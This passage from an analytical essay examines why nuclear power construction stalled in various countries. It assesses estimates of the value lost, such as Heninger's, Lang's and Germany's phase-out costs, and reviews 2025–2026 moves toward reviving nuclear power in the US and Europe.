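The French record makes it hard to blame American opponents and regulators for the whole rise in American costs. France had no independent nuclear regulator until 2006 and no American-style hearings, yet its reactors still became 50 to 100% more expensive. That increase was much smaller than the American one, and much of the difference could come from stable rules or from having one experienced builder. France had both, so their effects are hard to separate.

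### South Korea and China

South Korea followed a similar path, importing foreign designs and then learning to make the parts at home. Its standard reactor is now the APR1400, which produces about 1,400 megawatts. oEnergetice.cz's *Nuclear power in 2025, part 2* reported that the next APR1400 to start would be the fifth in South Korea and the ninth worldwide. South Korea was the only country in the seven-country cost data whose reported costs fell in the modern era.

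South Korea had 26 operating reactors and four under construction in September 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. Nuclear plants supplied 31% of its electricity in 2025. The country has been a democracy since the late 1980s. A president elected in 2017 tried to phase out nuclear power, but his successor reversed the policy. President Lee Jae-myung confirmed continued support for new reactors in January 2026.

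China started later and is now building far more than anyone else. It had 58 operating reactors in 2024, and the government has approved about ten new ones a year since 2022. By mid-2026 it had 36 under construction, more than 49% of the world total, according to US government figures in HumanProgress' *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016*. IAEA's *Under Construction* (January 2026) gives lower counts of 29 for China and two for South Korea.

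*Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on Chinese costs, using construction costs collected from public sources. The paper found that China's overnight cost per watt had halved by the early 2000s and has stayed roughly level since. Over earlier decades, the overnight cost per watt had risen about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France. Chinese reactors usually take five or six years to build.

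Liu and colleagues think the main cause was a deliberate effort to replace imports. From the 1990s to 2005, China bought foreign reactors while its own firms did the construction work and made the simpler parts. Between 2005 and 2010, Chinese manufacturers began making more difficult parts, including reactor cores, and builders started about 30 reactors of just two models. Some Chinese components, such as pumps and cranes, cost half as much as imported ones. Plants with a larger share of Chinese parts were cheaper, but other things improved over the same years, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the saving came from the parts.

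The state also removed most of the financial risk. State-owned developers get low-interest loans and stable prices for their electricity, and the central government approves each project. Nye also lists tax rebates and long-term purchase contracts in *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*. None of these measures directly lowers the overnight cost, but a builder that expects another order can keep its crews and factories busy.

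Chinese officials are less satisfied with the country's reactor costs than foreign admirers are. In September 2025 Wang Binghua, a former chairman of one of China's main nuclear companies, called the construction cost of its newest generation of reactors a serious and urgent problem (GMT8 Press, *State Nuclear Power Corporation's former chairman Wang Binghua*, 2025). These reactors have extra safety features, which China adopted faster after Fukushima. China has avoided the American rise in costs, but it has not shown that reactors keep getting cheaper as a country builds more of them.

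### Who could block a reactor

One explanation for these differences is the number of people and institutions that must consent to a project, which political scientists call veto players. Linda Cohen, Mathew McCubbins and Frances Rosenbluth applied the idea to Japan and the United States in a 1995 chapter. According to Wikisum's *Cohen, McCubbins, and Rosenbluth*, a set of student notes on the chapter, economists had shown that reactors cost more in the United States but had not explained why. The three researchers argued that an American utility had to satisfy federal regulators, courts and state officials, who all answered to different people. Each could demand more studies or change course after the utility had spent its money.

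In Japan, by their account, only the governing Liberal Democratic Party had a veto. As long as the party stayed in power, utilities could trust it not to abandon a plant just before completion. Japanese regulators also let utilities charge customers for plants under construction, a practice that many American states restricted or banned.

Other researchers count Japan's veto players differently. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Policy Gridlock in Japan* lists political leaders, ministries, private companies and prefectural governors, and argues that their ability to block change kept nuclear policy stable for half a century. Both accounts could be right about the effect of a veto, because a veto protects whatever happens by default. It makes a nuclear programme hard to stop once a country has committed to it, but makes reactors hard to build if each one needs fresh approval. One can therefore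 predict little from the number of veto players without also knowing what happens when they fail to agree.

Delmas and Heiman reach a similar conclusion about France and the United States. Economists usually expect independent courts and divided government to reassure investors, because no single politician can break a promise. Delmas and Heiman argue that this held for American reactors only until opponents organised, after which the same courts and committees gave them ways to challenge reactors. The timing fits this argument poorly. They date the American decline from about 1971, but orders peaked in 1973. By their own count, court cases against the NRC rose from 15 in 1975 to 83 in 1982. Most of these cases came after utilities had stopped ordering reactors, so they could not have deterred orders, though they could have helped stop unfinished plants from being completed.

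Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compares anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Kitschelt distinguishes how easily outsiders can influence a government's decisions from how well the government can carry them out, whereas a count of vetoes combines the two. France was closed to outsiders but good at carrying out its plans, so protesters turned to confrontation and lost. Sweden was open and effective, so opposition could change policy through parties and a referendum. The United States was open but less effective, and opponents could delay reactors without getting a national decision against them. West Germany was fairly closed but had trouble imposing its plans.

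This fits the four histories well, but a good fit is weak evidence when there are four combinations and only four countries. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb compared 18 wealthy countries before Chernobyl. Political institutions mattered there too, but so did public opinion, divisions among the elite and whether the movement's goal was practical. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* found that power plants tend to cost more and take longer to build where local governments have more authority, especially in the most democratic countries. Worldwide, this was also true of coal plants and dams, so part of the effect comes from the difficulty of building anything large rather than from fear of radiation.

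State ownership clearly helped France and China, because a government can carry debts and surpluses that would ruin a private company. But it didn't guarantee that building would continue. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority cancelled reactors, and Italy's state electricity company lost its nuclear programme after a referendum. Still, governments now back nearly all construction. Of the 66 reactors under construction in January 2026, 63 were either in countries with nuclear weapons or being built by companies those countries control, according to *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers*, which draws on an annual survey of the industry. The other three were in South Korea.

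France, Japan and South Korea built reactors partly because they had little domestic fuel, but Denmark and Italy also depended on imported oil and rejected nuclear power. China has enormous coal reserves and still builds reactors. A lack of fuel made nuclear power more valuable to a country, but the country's political system affected whether opponents could stop it.

A government that ignores opponents may also put its reactors at risk of being abandoned if it falls. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos pushed through a plant at Bataan while suppressing dissent. Lovering recounts in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that the plant became a symbol of his regime's corruption, and that the country mothballed it within months of his fall in 1986.

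### Democracies after Chernobyl

If open political systems make restraint easier, an accident should slow construction more in democracies than elsewhere. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary study, tested this with data on the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear plant. It classified 15 of them as democracies and 19 as non-democracies, based on how democratic they were in 1985. It then compared each country's yearly change in the number of operating reactors before and after the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

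| Method | Democracies | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison within each country | −0.70 (0.23) | +0.01 (0.09) |
| Also adjusting for income per person | −1.19 (0.37) | −0.28 (0.10) |
| Also adjusting for each country's trend | −1.01 (0.33) | −0.30 (0.11) |

The figures are reactors per country per year, with standard errors in brackets. Each adjustment starts from the simple comparison. By the simplest estimate, the average democracy added 0.7 fewer reactors per year after Chernobyl, or about ten fewer per year across all 15 democracies. The other countries slowed only slightly, but they had been building less before the accident.

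The difference is large, but Chernobyl probably did not cause most of it. A reactor enters these figures when it starts operating, many years after a utility orders it. In the United States, the gap between order and operation had grown to almost 13 years by 1979. In 1973, American utilities placed the last orders that led to completed plants, so the supply of new plants was going to run out in about 1986 even without the accident. France, another of the democracies, slowed down because it had too much electricity. New orders or construction starts would be a better measure of Chernobyl's effect.

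Sorting countries by their politics in 1985 also puts South Korea and Taiwan among the non-democracies. Both later became democracies, at about the same time. South Korea kept building reactors after that, while Taiwan completed a phase-out of nuclear power in 2025. Democracy made it possible to reject nuclear power but did not determine whether a country would do so.

Makarin and colleagues suspect that coal, oil and gas companies took advantage of the fear Chernobyl caused. They studied votes in the US Congress from 1979 to 2014 and found that donations from these companies became linked with votes against nuclear power only after the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. An earlier version of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), found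 a larger slowdown in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves.

Votes after 1986 cannot explain why American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, but such lobbying could have helped keep the market closed. If it did, the stall was partly due to rival companies protecting their sales, which is not what AI Impacts means by resisting a temptation.

### Did American rules slow the technology everywhere?

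Heninger also claims that American regulation seems to have held back nuclear research around the world. The evidence is that countries still building reactors use designs from before 1970. Even the unusual reactors follow old designs. A Chinese reactor that holds its fuel in small balls instead of rods began producing power in 2021, but it follows a German one that ran from 1967 to 1988. China's experimental molten-salt reactor follows one that ran at Oak Ridge in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969.

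Builders have changed reactor designs a great deal, though not the basic types. France's N4 reactors had new steam generators, new pumps and a digital control room, and produced two-thirds more power than the first French series. China and South Korea also developed their own models from imported ones.

It is also doubtful that American regulation explains why the basic reactor types are so old. France chose American water-cooled reactors in 1969, before the Calvert Cliffs judgment and most of the stricter rules, because they looked cheaper and easier to export than its own. German engineers could develop their pebble-bed reactor without American approval.

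The French state also paid for Superphénix, a full-sized fast breeder reactor. Breeders make new fuel from uranium that ordinary reactors cannot use, and planners expected them to replace water-cooled reactors. In 1987 sodium, the liquid metal that cooled Superphénix, leaked from a tank that engineers could not repair. The project failed despite supportive officials and a weak regulator, and the reactor shut for good at the end of 1996, having cost about 65 billion francs over its life by one estimate.

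Experience with new designs gave builders good reason to keep using old ones. France's N4 reactors took twice as long to build as the first French reactors, and France never exported one. All nine reactors it did export were copies of its early Westinghouse type. Countries that want cheap reactors tend to repeat a model that works, so the use of an old design may reflect sensible standardisation rather than stifled research.

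Heninger's claim is more convincing as a point about other countries losing examples to copy. France based its early reactors on plants at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania and North Anna in Virginia, and its larger ones on a plant in South Texas. The N4, the first series France designed without an American model, had the most trouble. If American utilities had kept building, other countries would probably have had newer plants to copy, but nobody knows whether those plants would have been cheaper or safer than the ones those countries built.

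## How much value was given up, and who lost it?

The value of the reactors that were never built depends on what they would have cost and which power plants they would have replaced. If they had replaced coal plants, the United States might have gained tens of billions of dollars and saved thousands of lives a year. If they had replaced modern gas plants, it would have gained much less. In both cases, most of the benefit would have come from cleaner air and less climate change.

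### Heninger's estimate for the United States

Heninger starts from an American electricity market of about 4,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, or a million megawatt-hours (MWh). The estimate supposes that nuclear power took another 20% of this market, which would double its share. AI Impacts considers a shift of that size achievable without rebuilding much of the grid, because coal's share fell from 45% to 20% between 2010 and 2022 while gas rose from 24% to 40%. If the new reactors replaced coal, the yearly gains would be:

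- **Electricity costs:** 20% of 4,000 TWh is 800 TWh. A saving of $20 per MWh comes to $16 billion.
- **Deaths:** At 25 deaths per TWh, coal plants producing 800 TWh would cause about 20,000 deaths. Reactors would cause about 24, and most of the deaths behind that rate came from the evacuation around Fukushima.
- **Climate:** Coal plants emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigawatt-hour, or 640 million tonnes for 800 TWh. At $51 of damage per tonne, that is about $33 billion.

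If the reactors replaced gas plants instead, the direct saving would nearly vanish, because Heninger's cheap reactor would cost about as much as gas. Deaths avoided would fall to about 2,400 and climate damage avoided to about $20 billion. By 2022 gas supplied twice as much electricity as coal. Coal supplied only 20%, the same share that Heninger wants to replace, so the coal estimate assumes that the reactors would replace every remaining coal plant and no gas plants.

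The direct saving of $16 billion is 4% of the roughly $400 billion that Americans spend on electricity each year, and less than 0.1% of 2021 GDP, which was about $23 trillion. Adding avoided climate damage brings the total to $49 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. Economists valued each death at $7.9 million in a study of Germany, and at that value 20,000 avoided deaths add $158 billion. The total is then about 0.9% of GDP, with more than three-quarters of it coming from avoided deaths.

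### Is the coal death rate right?

Heninger's rate is probably too high for American coal plants today. According to *Exploring Regional Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Exposure Reduction Pathways*, a study of the Illinois power grid, fine particles from all American electricity generation cause about 10,000 premature deaths a year. Even if coal plants caused all of them while generating 800 TWh, their rate would be 12.5 deaths per TWh, half of Heninger's. Coal also harms people in other ways, such as mining accidents, so the full rate could be somewhat higher.

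Coal did more damage in the past. Henneman, Choirat and colleagues (2023), in *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*, estimated exposure to fine particles from 480 American coal units between 1999 and 2020 and compared it with death records from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. *Health impact assessment of PM2.5 from uncovered coal trains* reports their total as 460,000 deaths from this pollution, or about 21,000 a year. If coal supplied an average of 40% of a market of 4,000 TWh a year, that is about 13 deaths per TWh.

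This average hides a large improvement. The Illinois study notes that the health and environmental damage caused by American utilities fell by almost half between 2008 and 2014, because of regulation and the switch from coal to gas and renewables. Reactors built in the 1980s would therefore have saved more lives a year in their first decades than they would now. An extra 800 TWh a year would have replaced almost half of coal's output in 2010, and perhaps saved about 10,000 lives a year between 1999 and 2020.

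### Could reactors have been that cheap?

The $20 saving also assumes a low-cost reactor of a kind that no American utility has built in decades. Heninger takes a cost of $150 per MWh from the range published by Lazard, an investment bank, and assumes that construction accounts for 80% of it. That leaves $30 for fuel and operation, close to Lazard's estimate of $29 for existing reactors. If construction cost a quarter as much, as in South Korea, it would fall from $120 to $30, and the total would fall to $60. Lazard's estimates for coal run from about $65 to $159, so the saving could be between $5 and $99. Heninger chooses a cautious $20, which implies that coal costs $80.

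Cutting construction costs by three-quarters would be much harder. To match coal at $80 per MWh, a reactor's construction cost would have to fall from $120 to $50, a cut of 58%. If better regulation had cut it by 30%, nuclear power would still have cost $114. Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Nuclear Energy Meets Climate Change* argues that regulatory scrutiny is not the main reason for rising costs, citing Eash-Gates and colleagues, who attributed 30% of the increase for containment buildings to safety. The true share for safety is probably higher, but better regulation alone still doesn't seem able to cut construction costs by three-quarters.

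The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions. Each row assumes reactors replace 800 TWh of other generation a year. A negative saving means the reactors cost more than the plants they replace.

| Plants replaced | Cost of nuclear power per MWh | Direct saving | Deaths avoided | Climate damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal at $80, Heninger's death rate | $60 | $16 billion | 20,000 | $33 billion |
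| Coal at $80, half that death rate | $60 | $16 billion | 10,000 | $33 billion |
| Coal at $80, half that death rate | $150 | −$56 billion | 10,000 | $33 billion |
| Gas at $60 | $60 | None | 2,400 | $20 billion |
| Gas at $60 | $150 | −$72 billion | 2,400 | $20 billion |

The third row shows that replacing coal could be worthwhile even with expensive reactors. At $7.9 million per death, the health and climate benefits are about $112 billion, twice the extra cost of $56 billion. But the companies and customers who pay for electricity would see only the extra cost. Replacing gas with expensive reactors would not be worthwhile, because the benefits of about $39 billion are less than the extra cost of $72 billion.

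Heninger's 800 TWh would also take about 100 large reactors, as many as the whole American fleet. Without opposition and new safety rules, a few dozen more of the reactors on order might have been completed despite the slump of the 1970s and 1980s. Thirty-six more reactors of 1,000 megawatts each, running 90% of the time, would produce about 280 TWh a year. If they replaced coal power, which causes 12.5 deaths per TWh, they would save about 3,500 lives and avoid $12 billion of climate damage a year. This estimate may be too low, because cheaper reactors might have brought new orders later, but it is closer than Heninger's total to the country's loss from safety concern alone.

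### Lang's much larger estimate

A far larger estimate assumes that reactors would have kept getting cheaper. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) uses the same seven-country cost data as Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016). It plots each reactor's overnight cost against the total capacity that builders worldwide had started by then. American costs fell until the world total reached 32 gigawatts, in the late 1960s, and then rose steeply.

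Lang fitted a separate curve to each period, of the form

cost = a × (cumulative capacity)^b

The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time capacity doubles. The early American rate was 23%, and the early curve gives a cost of about $980 per kilowatt at the turning point. Capacity then grew from 32 to 497 gigawatts by 2015, or almost four doublings. At the early rate, that growth would have cut the cost to about 35% of its earlier level, or $349 per kilowatt. The actual American cost in 2015 was $3,881, about eleven times as much.

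| Country | Early learning rate | Later learning rate | Projected cost in 2015, $ per kilowatt | Actual cost in 2015, $ per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | −94% | 349 | 3,881 |
| Canada | 27% | −23% | 614 | about 4,000 |
| France | 34% | −28% | 257 | 4,797 |
| Germany | 28% | −82% | 334 | about 5,000 |
| Japan | 35% | −56% | 485 | 3,676 |
| India | 7% | −54% | 739 | about 2,000 |

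The costs are in 2010 dollars, and the rounded ones are Lang's assumptions.

Lang then estimated how many more reactors the world might have built. In one scenario, builders kept completing 30 gigawatts a year after 1985, roughly the rate of the mid-1980s, and the world would have had 1,096 gigawatts in operation by 2015 instead of 383. In the other, construction kept accelerating as it had between 1960 and 1976, and the 2015 total would have been 2,366 gigawatts. Lang counted 60 deaths avoided for each terawatt-hour of coal power that the extra nuclear electricity replaced, and 4 for each terawatt-hour of gas power. The slower scenario would have avoided about 4.2 million deaths and 69 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the faster one about 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes.

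Lang's projected costs are too low to believe. According to AI Impacts, Lazard's range for building an American gas plant starts at $700 per kilowatt. Lang's American reactor would cost half that, even though it needs a reactor core, cooling systems and a containment building in addition to a turbine and generator. With faster construction, Lang's French reactor would cost $89 per kilowatt. The cost curve behind these projections must flatten at some point, regardless of regulation.

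The early learning rates are also a poor guide to later ones, because they come from demonstration reactors and loss-making turnkey plants. Lang acknowledges that American coal plants also became more expensive after 1968, though their cost less than doubled while that of reactors rose about sevenfold. The calculation does not adjust for the causes that raised both.

Lang replies that no physical or technical obstacle prevented the early rates from continuing, and points to other industries. The cost of American air travel fell by 27% for each doubling of passenger-miles between 1960 and 2013, and solar panels have had learning rates of 10 to 47%. Lang calculates that South Korea's reactors have had a rate of 33% since 1972. But that is the rate for each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity, and the rate for each doubling of the capacity South Korea itself built was only 12%. Airlines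 and solar panel makers can also repeat the same product thousands of times, which reactor builders have never done.

The death estimates have their own problems. Lang took the rate of 60 deaths per TWh from a blog, and thinks it may be too low for the period because coal plants used to be dirtier. Lang also cites estimates of 77 for China and 99 for India, so the rate may suit Asian coal plants, but it is far above anything the American evidence supports. Lang also assumes that electricity demand would have stayed at its actual level. In the faster scenario, reactors would have replaced all coal power and 76% of gas power by 2015, which Lang concedes is unlikely. Very cheap reactors would have increased demand, so some of their output would have gone to new uses instead of replacing coal.

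In the faster scenario, the world has 1,152 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000. Lang compares this with a 1977 forecast of 913 to 1,722 gigawatts for that year, but the forecast is weak support because energy forecasts from the 1970s overshot by so much. The study is better evidence that something changed abruptly around 1970 than of how much was lost as a result. AI Impacts nevertheless cites it as its source for the claim that regulation and opposition slowed the development of cheaper reactors.

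### What Germany lost by closing reactors

The estimate for Germany is more reliable because its reactors were already built, so it doesn't require guessing construction costs. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that closing more than half of the country's nuclear capacity after Fukushima cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

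To estimate what would have happened without the reactor closures, researchers trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from German power plants. The model learned to predict each plant's output from conditions such as electricity demand, fuel prices, the supply of renewable power and limits on transmission, as Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase*. The researchers then ran it twice for each hour from 2010 to 2019, once with the closures and once without them. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the policy. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity.

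AI Impacts uses older figures, from a 2019 working paper that covered the years to 2017. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) summarises its results. Ten reactors had closed, which removed 53 TWh of nuclear power a year. The closures increased output from fossil-fuel plants by 15%, imports by 37% and wholesale prices by 4%. The yearly costs were:

| Cost or benefit | Amount per year |
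|---|---|
| Extra cost of electricity | $1.6 billion |
| 36 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at $50 a tonne | $1.8 billion |
| 1,100 deaths at $7.9 million each | $8.7 billion |
| Lower accident risk and less waste | less than $0.2 billion saved |

The working paper's total of about $12 billion is well above the published range, even allowing for the different currencies. The estimate of 1,100 deaths also comes from the working paper, so it is not final. It counts only deaths in Germany, although some of the replacement power came from neighbouring countries.

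The benefit of avoiding accidents and waste is estimated at about $3 per MWh. Accident risk is hard to price because severe accidents are rare and can be extremely expensive, so the true benefit could be several times higher. But it would have to be at least 15 times higher to match even the bottom of the published range. If a severe accident would cost €300 billion, avoiding that risk would justify a loss of €3 billion a year only if the closed reactors together had at least a 1% chance of such an accident each year. For ten reactors, that is one accident per thousand reactor-years (years of operation by a single reactor). American plants have run for several thousand reactor-years with one core meltdown, which released little radiation.

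*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study that takes the risk of nuclear accidents seriously, says that the intense focus on nuclear risk after Fukushima may hide the harm from air pollution. It calls for a careful comparison of the risks of nuclear power with those of other energy sources.

Supporters of the phase-out argue that it gave Germany cleaner power in the long run. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* says that closing reactors sped up investment in wind and solar power, which lowered their cost worldwide, and that the claim that the closures raised emissions therefore "does not seem valid". The German estimates leave out this effect on global prices, which may be real. But Deschenes reports that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear power after the researchers allowed for faster growth in renewables. Germany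 could also have built the same wind and solar plants, kept its reactors and burned less coal. The supporters' argument works only if the country would have built far less renewable power without the phase-out.

In most other estimates, the closures also raised emissions, but the amounts differ. *Nuclear phase-out* summarises simulations in which running the reactors until 2038 would have avoided 45 to 70 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report from an environmental group that supports nuclear power, puts the cost of the extra carbon dioxide at €74 billion, using a price of €78 a tonne. That implies about 950 million tonnes, or roughly 65 million a year since 2011. The working paper's estimate was 36 million a year, but it did not cover the last seven closures.

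Italy's loss is much less certain. The government that tried to revive nuclear power in 2008 said that abandoning it had cost more than €50 billion. That is about €2.4 billion a year over the 21 years from the 1987 referendum to 2008, while AI Impacts gives €1.8 billion a year. Both figures depend on the government's claim, made when it was trying to win support for new reactors.

### Who could have captured the value?

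In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts' essay on its three case studies (since retitled), Rick Korzekwa raises the concern that a large benefit to society does not tempt anyone who cannot collect it. Much of nuclear power's benefit would have been to public health, and it is hard to name anyone who could have captured it. Across all three cases, Korzekwa is unsure whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. He calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

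American utilities had an incentive to build expensive plants because state commissions let them earn a return on construction spending. By recent federal estimates, 1,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity costs about $7 billion to build, and the same amount of coal capacity costs about $4.1 billion. At a quarter of the American price, the reactor would cost $1.8 billion. If a commission allowed a return one percentage point higher than investors require, the utility's extra profit in the first year would be $70 million on the expensive reactor, $41 million on the coal plant and $18 million on the cheap reactor. The reactor that would save customers the most money would therefore be the least profitable choice for the utility.

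The expensive reactor was attractive to a utility only while customers bore the risk. If the commission disallowed a tenth of its cost, shareholders would lose $700 million, or ten years of that extra profit. Once allowed returns fell below what investors required, as they had for many utilities by 1981, a more expensive plant meant a larger loss. By then American utilities had little reason to want a reactor, even if other people might have benefited from one.

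Cheap reactors would have saved customers money, but too little for most of them to notice. Heninger's $16 billion, spread over 4,000 TWh, comes to 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $40 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. The people who would have lived longer could not campaign for reactors, because nobody can tell which deaths coal smoke caused. People who lived near a proposed reactor knew it could affect them, so they could campaign against it.

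Governments had stronger reasons to want more nuclear power. Korzekwa points out that some of them already spend money to improve public health and reduce pollution, for example by subsidising solar panels. At $7.9 million per death, avoiding 10,000 deaths a year would be worth $79 billion a year to the United States, far more than the direct saving. A single country would get only part of the $33 billion climate benefit, because the $51 per tonne includes damage all over the world. If Americans suffered 15% of that damage, their share would be about $5 billion.

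The officials who let the American market collapse in the 1970s knew that coal smoke was harmful, but they could not have weighed these figures, because the estimates of deaths and climate damage used here came decades later. For them, the main attractions of nuclear power were the prospects of cheaper electricity and less dependence on imported oil, and by 1975 rising construction costs had made cheaper electricity doubtful.

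The German government of 2011 is a better example of an actor giving up something valuable. Its reactors were already built, so keeping them would have cost little, and most of the people who would have benefited were its own citizens. The reactors' owners lost less than one might expect because, as Toulouse School of Economics notes, they also owned coal plants that could sell more power. German customers paid higher prices, and people living downwind of coal plants bore most of the harm. But the government had not compared the costs and benefits before it decided, and in a 2015 survey 81% of Germans still supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that this support may partly reflect a lack of information about what the closures cost. If so, Germany gave up a great deal but was not much tempted to keep it.

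## Has the restraint lasted?

By December 2026 most governments that had turned away from nuclear power were reconsidering, but this had led to few new reactors. The United States wants to quadruple its nuclear capacity, yet no American power reactor was under construction at the start of 2026. Belgium has repealed its phase-out and Italy has passed a law to prepare for new reactors, but neither country has started building any.

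### The American target and the permits so far

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up the NRC's work. President Trump went further in May 2025 with four executive orders. They set a target of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100, and called for ten large reactors under construction by 2030. They also gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor, and required it to rewrite its rules and reconsider its radiation standards.

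To reach the target, the country would have to add 300 gigawatts in 24 years, or 12.5 gigawatts a year. That is about eleven reactors of Vogtle's size every year, not counting replacements for reactors that close. The number of operable American reactors rose by 13 in 1974, but the country never kept up that pace.

The NRC's recent permits are for much smaller plants. In September 2026 it approved a 300-megawatt small modular reactor, a type that builders hope to assemble largely from factory-made parts, for the Tennessee Valley Authority at Clinch River, Tennessee. The NRC (2026) announced that the review took 14 months, which is close to the average for utilities that applied in 1967. The comparison makes the new process look slightly faster than it is, because regulators had reviewed the site before. It already had an early permit from 2019, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves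 Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026).

In November the agency approved Long Mott in Texas, where four 80-megawatt reactors would supply steam and electricity to a Dow chemical plant. The NRC (2026) counted this as its third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year. But Dow has not decided whether to build, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). The company expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and the nuclear plant would open early in the next decade.

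Both projects still need an operating licence. They are using the older two-step process rather than the single licence that Vogtle's owners used, which brings back the risk of finishing a plant and then waiting for permission to run it.

Long Mott's design could also deprive opponents of an old tactic. Its fuel consists of coated particles meant to hold in radioactive material at very high temperatures, so the designer, X-energy, expects an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, compared with ten miles for a conventional plant. With a zone that small, a county could hardly block a reactor by refusing to plan an evacuation, as Suffolk County tried to do at Shoreham.

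### Reopening closed plants

Companies are also trying to restart three closed American plants, all with federal help (Larson, 2026, *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*). They are Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, now called Crane. Together they would provide about 2.2 gigawatts. Their owners closed them between 2019 and 2022, mainly because the plants were losing money or had no buyer willing to pay enough, so reopening them reverses commercial decisions more than political ones.

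Palisades is the furthest along. In late October the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said it might restart by the end of November (Carmody and Smith, 2026, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*). On 30 November the plant's fuel was loaded, but it was still in cold shutdown (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*). Loading had stopped in September after a fuel assembly tilted, and workers needed a purpose-built machine to retrieve it. They still had to test the control and safety systems before starting the chain reaction. Even though the reactor was already built, the restart has taken more than four years from the plant's closure.

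Public opinion has become more favourable. Gallup found Americans evenly split on nuclear power in 2019 and 61% in favour by March 2025. Gallup asked about nuclear power in general, however, and the polls from the 1970s showed less support for a plant nearby than for nuclear power in general.

### Data centres as customers

Growing demand for electricity is now helping the American nuclear industry, whose first boom ended partly because demand was weak. American electricity use grew very little for about 15 years before companies began building large data centres for AI. Data centres used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that their share could reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

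Data centres run day and night, which suits a reactor, and some of their owners can afford to pay extra for reliable power. Couture and van de Wiel (2026), in *The Nuclear Renaissance*, list the main agreements:

| Company | Existing or reopened plants | New small reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Clinton and plants owned by Vistra, from 2027 | TerraPower and Oklo, in the 2030s |
| Amazon | Susquehanna, 1.9 gigawatts, from 2029 | X-energy, target of 5 gigawatts by 2039 |
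| Google | Duane Arnold, 0.6 gigawatts, from 2029 | Kairos Power, 0.5 gigawatts by 2035 |
| Microsoft | Crane, 0.8 gigawatts, from late 2027 | None listed |

Meta's agreements could cover 6.6 gigawatts by 2035, but totals like this overstate how much new capacity the companies are paying for. Amazon's purchase from Susquehanna, which has been running since the 1980s, adds no new reactor, though such contracts can keep old plants open. Duane Arnold and Crane would add 1.4 gigawatts. Most of the remaining new capacity depends on small reactors that their designers have never built commercially.

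The contracts do help independent power companies, whose lenders worry that nobody will buy a reactor's output at a high enough price. Microsoft's 20-year contract for Crane removes much of that worry. The contract does not necessarily protect the owner if construction costs more than planned, which is the greater risk for a new reactor.

Electricity demand could also fall short of forecasts again, as it did in the 1970s. A technology company that needs less computing than it expected could drop its plans for new reactors.

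### Europe's reversals

Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) describes a broad change in European politics. Fifteen of the European Union's 27 members now belong to an alliance that promotes nuclear power, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium chairs European Nuclear Alliance* (2026). The table covers seven countries that had rejected or restricted nuclear power, and none of them has begun a new reactor since 2022.

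| Country | Restriction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2003 law to close reactors and ban new ones | Parliament repealed it in May 2025 |
| Italy | No nuclear power since 1990 | A September 2026 law tells the government to write rules for new reactors |
| Sweden | Limits on the number and location of reactors | Parliament lifted them from 2024; companies are seeking state aid |
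| Switzerland | Ban on new reactors, which voters approved in 2017 | Parliament voted to lift it in June 2026; opponents want a referendum |
| Spain | 2019 plan to close all reactors by 2035 | Government extended two reactors; election winners promised to repeal the plan |
| Denmark | 1985 decision to exclude nuclear power | Government announced a study of new reactor types in 2025 |
| Germany | Phase-out laws of 2002 and 2011 | All reactors closed; no repeal |

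In Belgium, two more reactors shut down within seven months of the repeal, leaving two of the original seven in operation. The state is now negotiating to buy all seven from their owner. The two sides still disagreed about the price in November and postponed their target date for an outline agreement to 12 December, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026).

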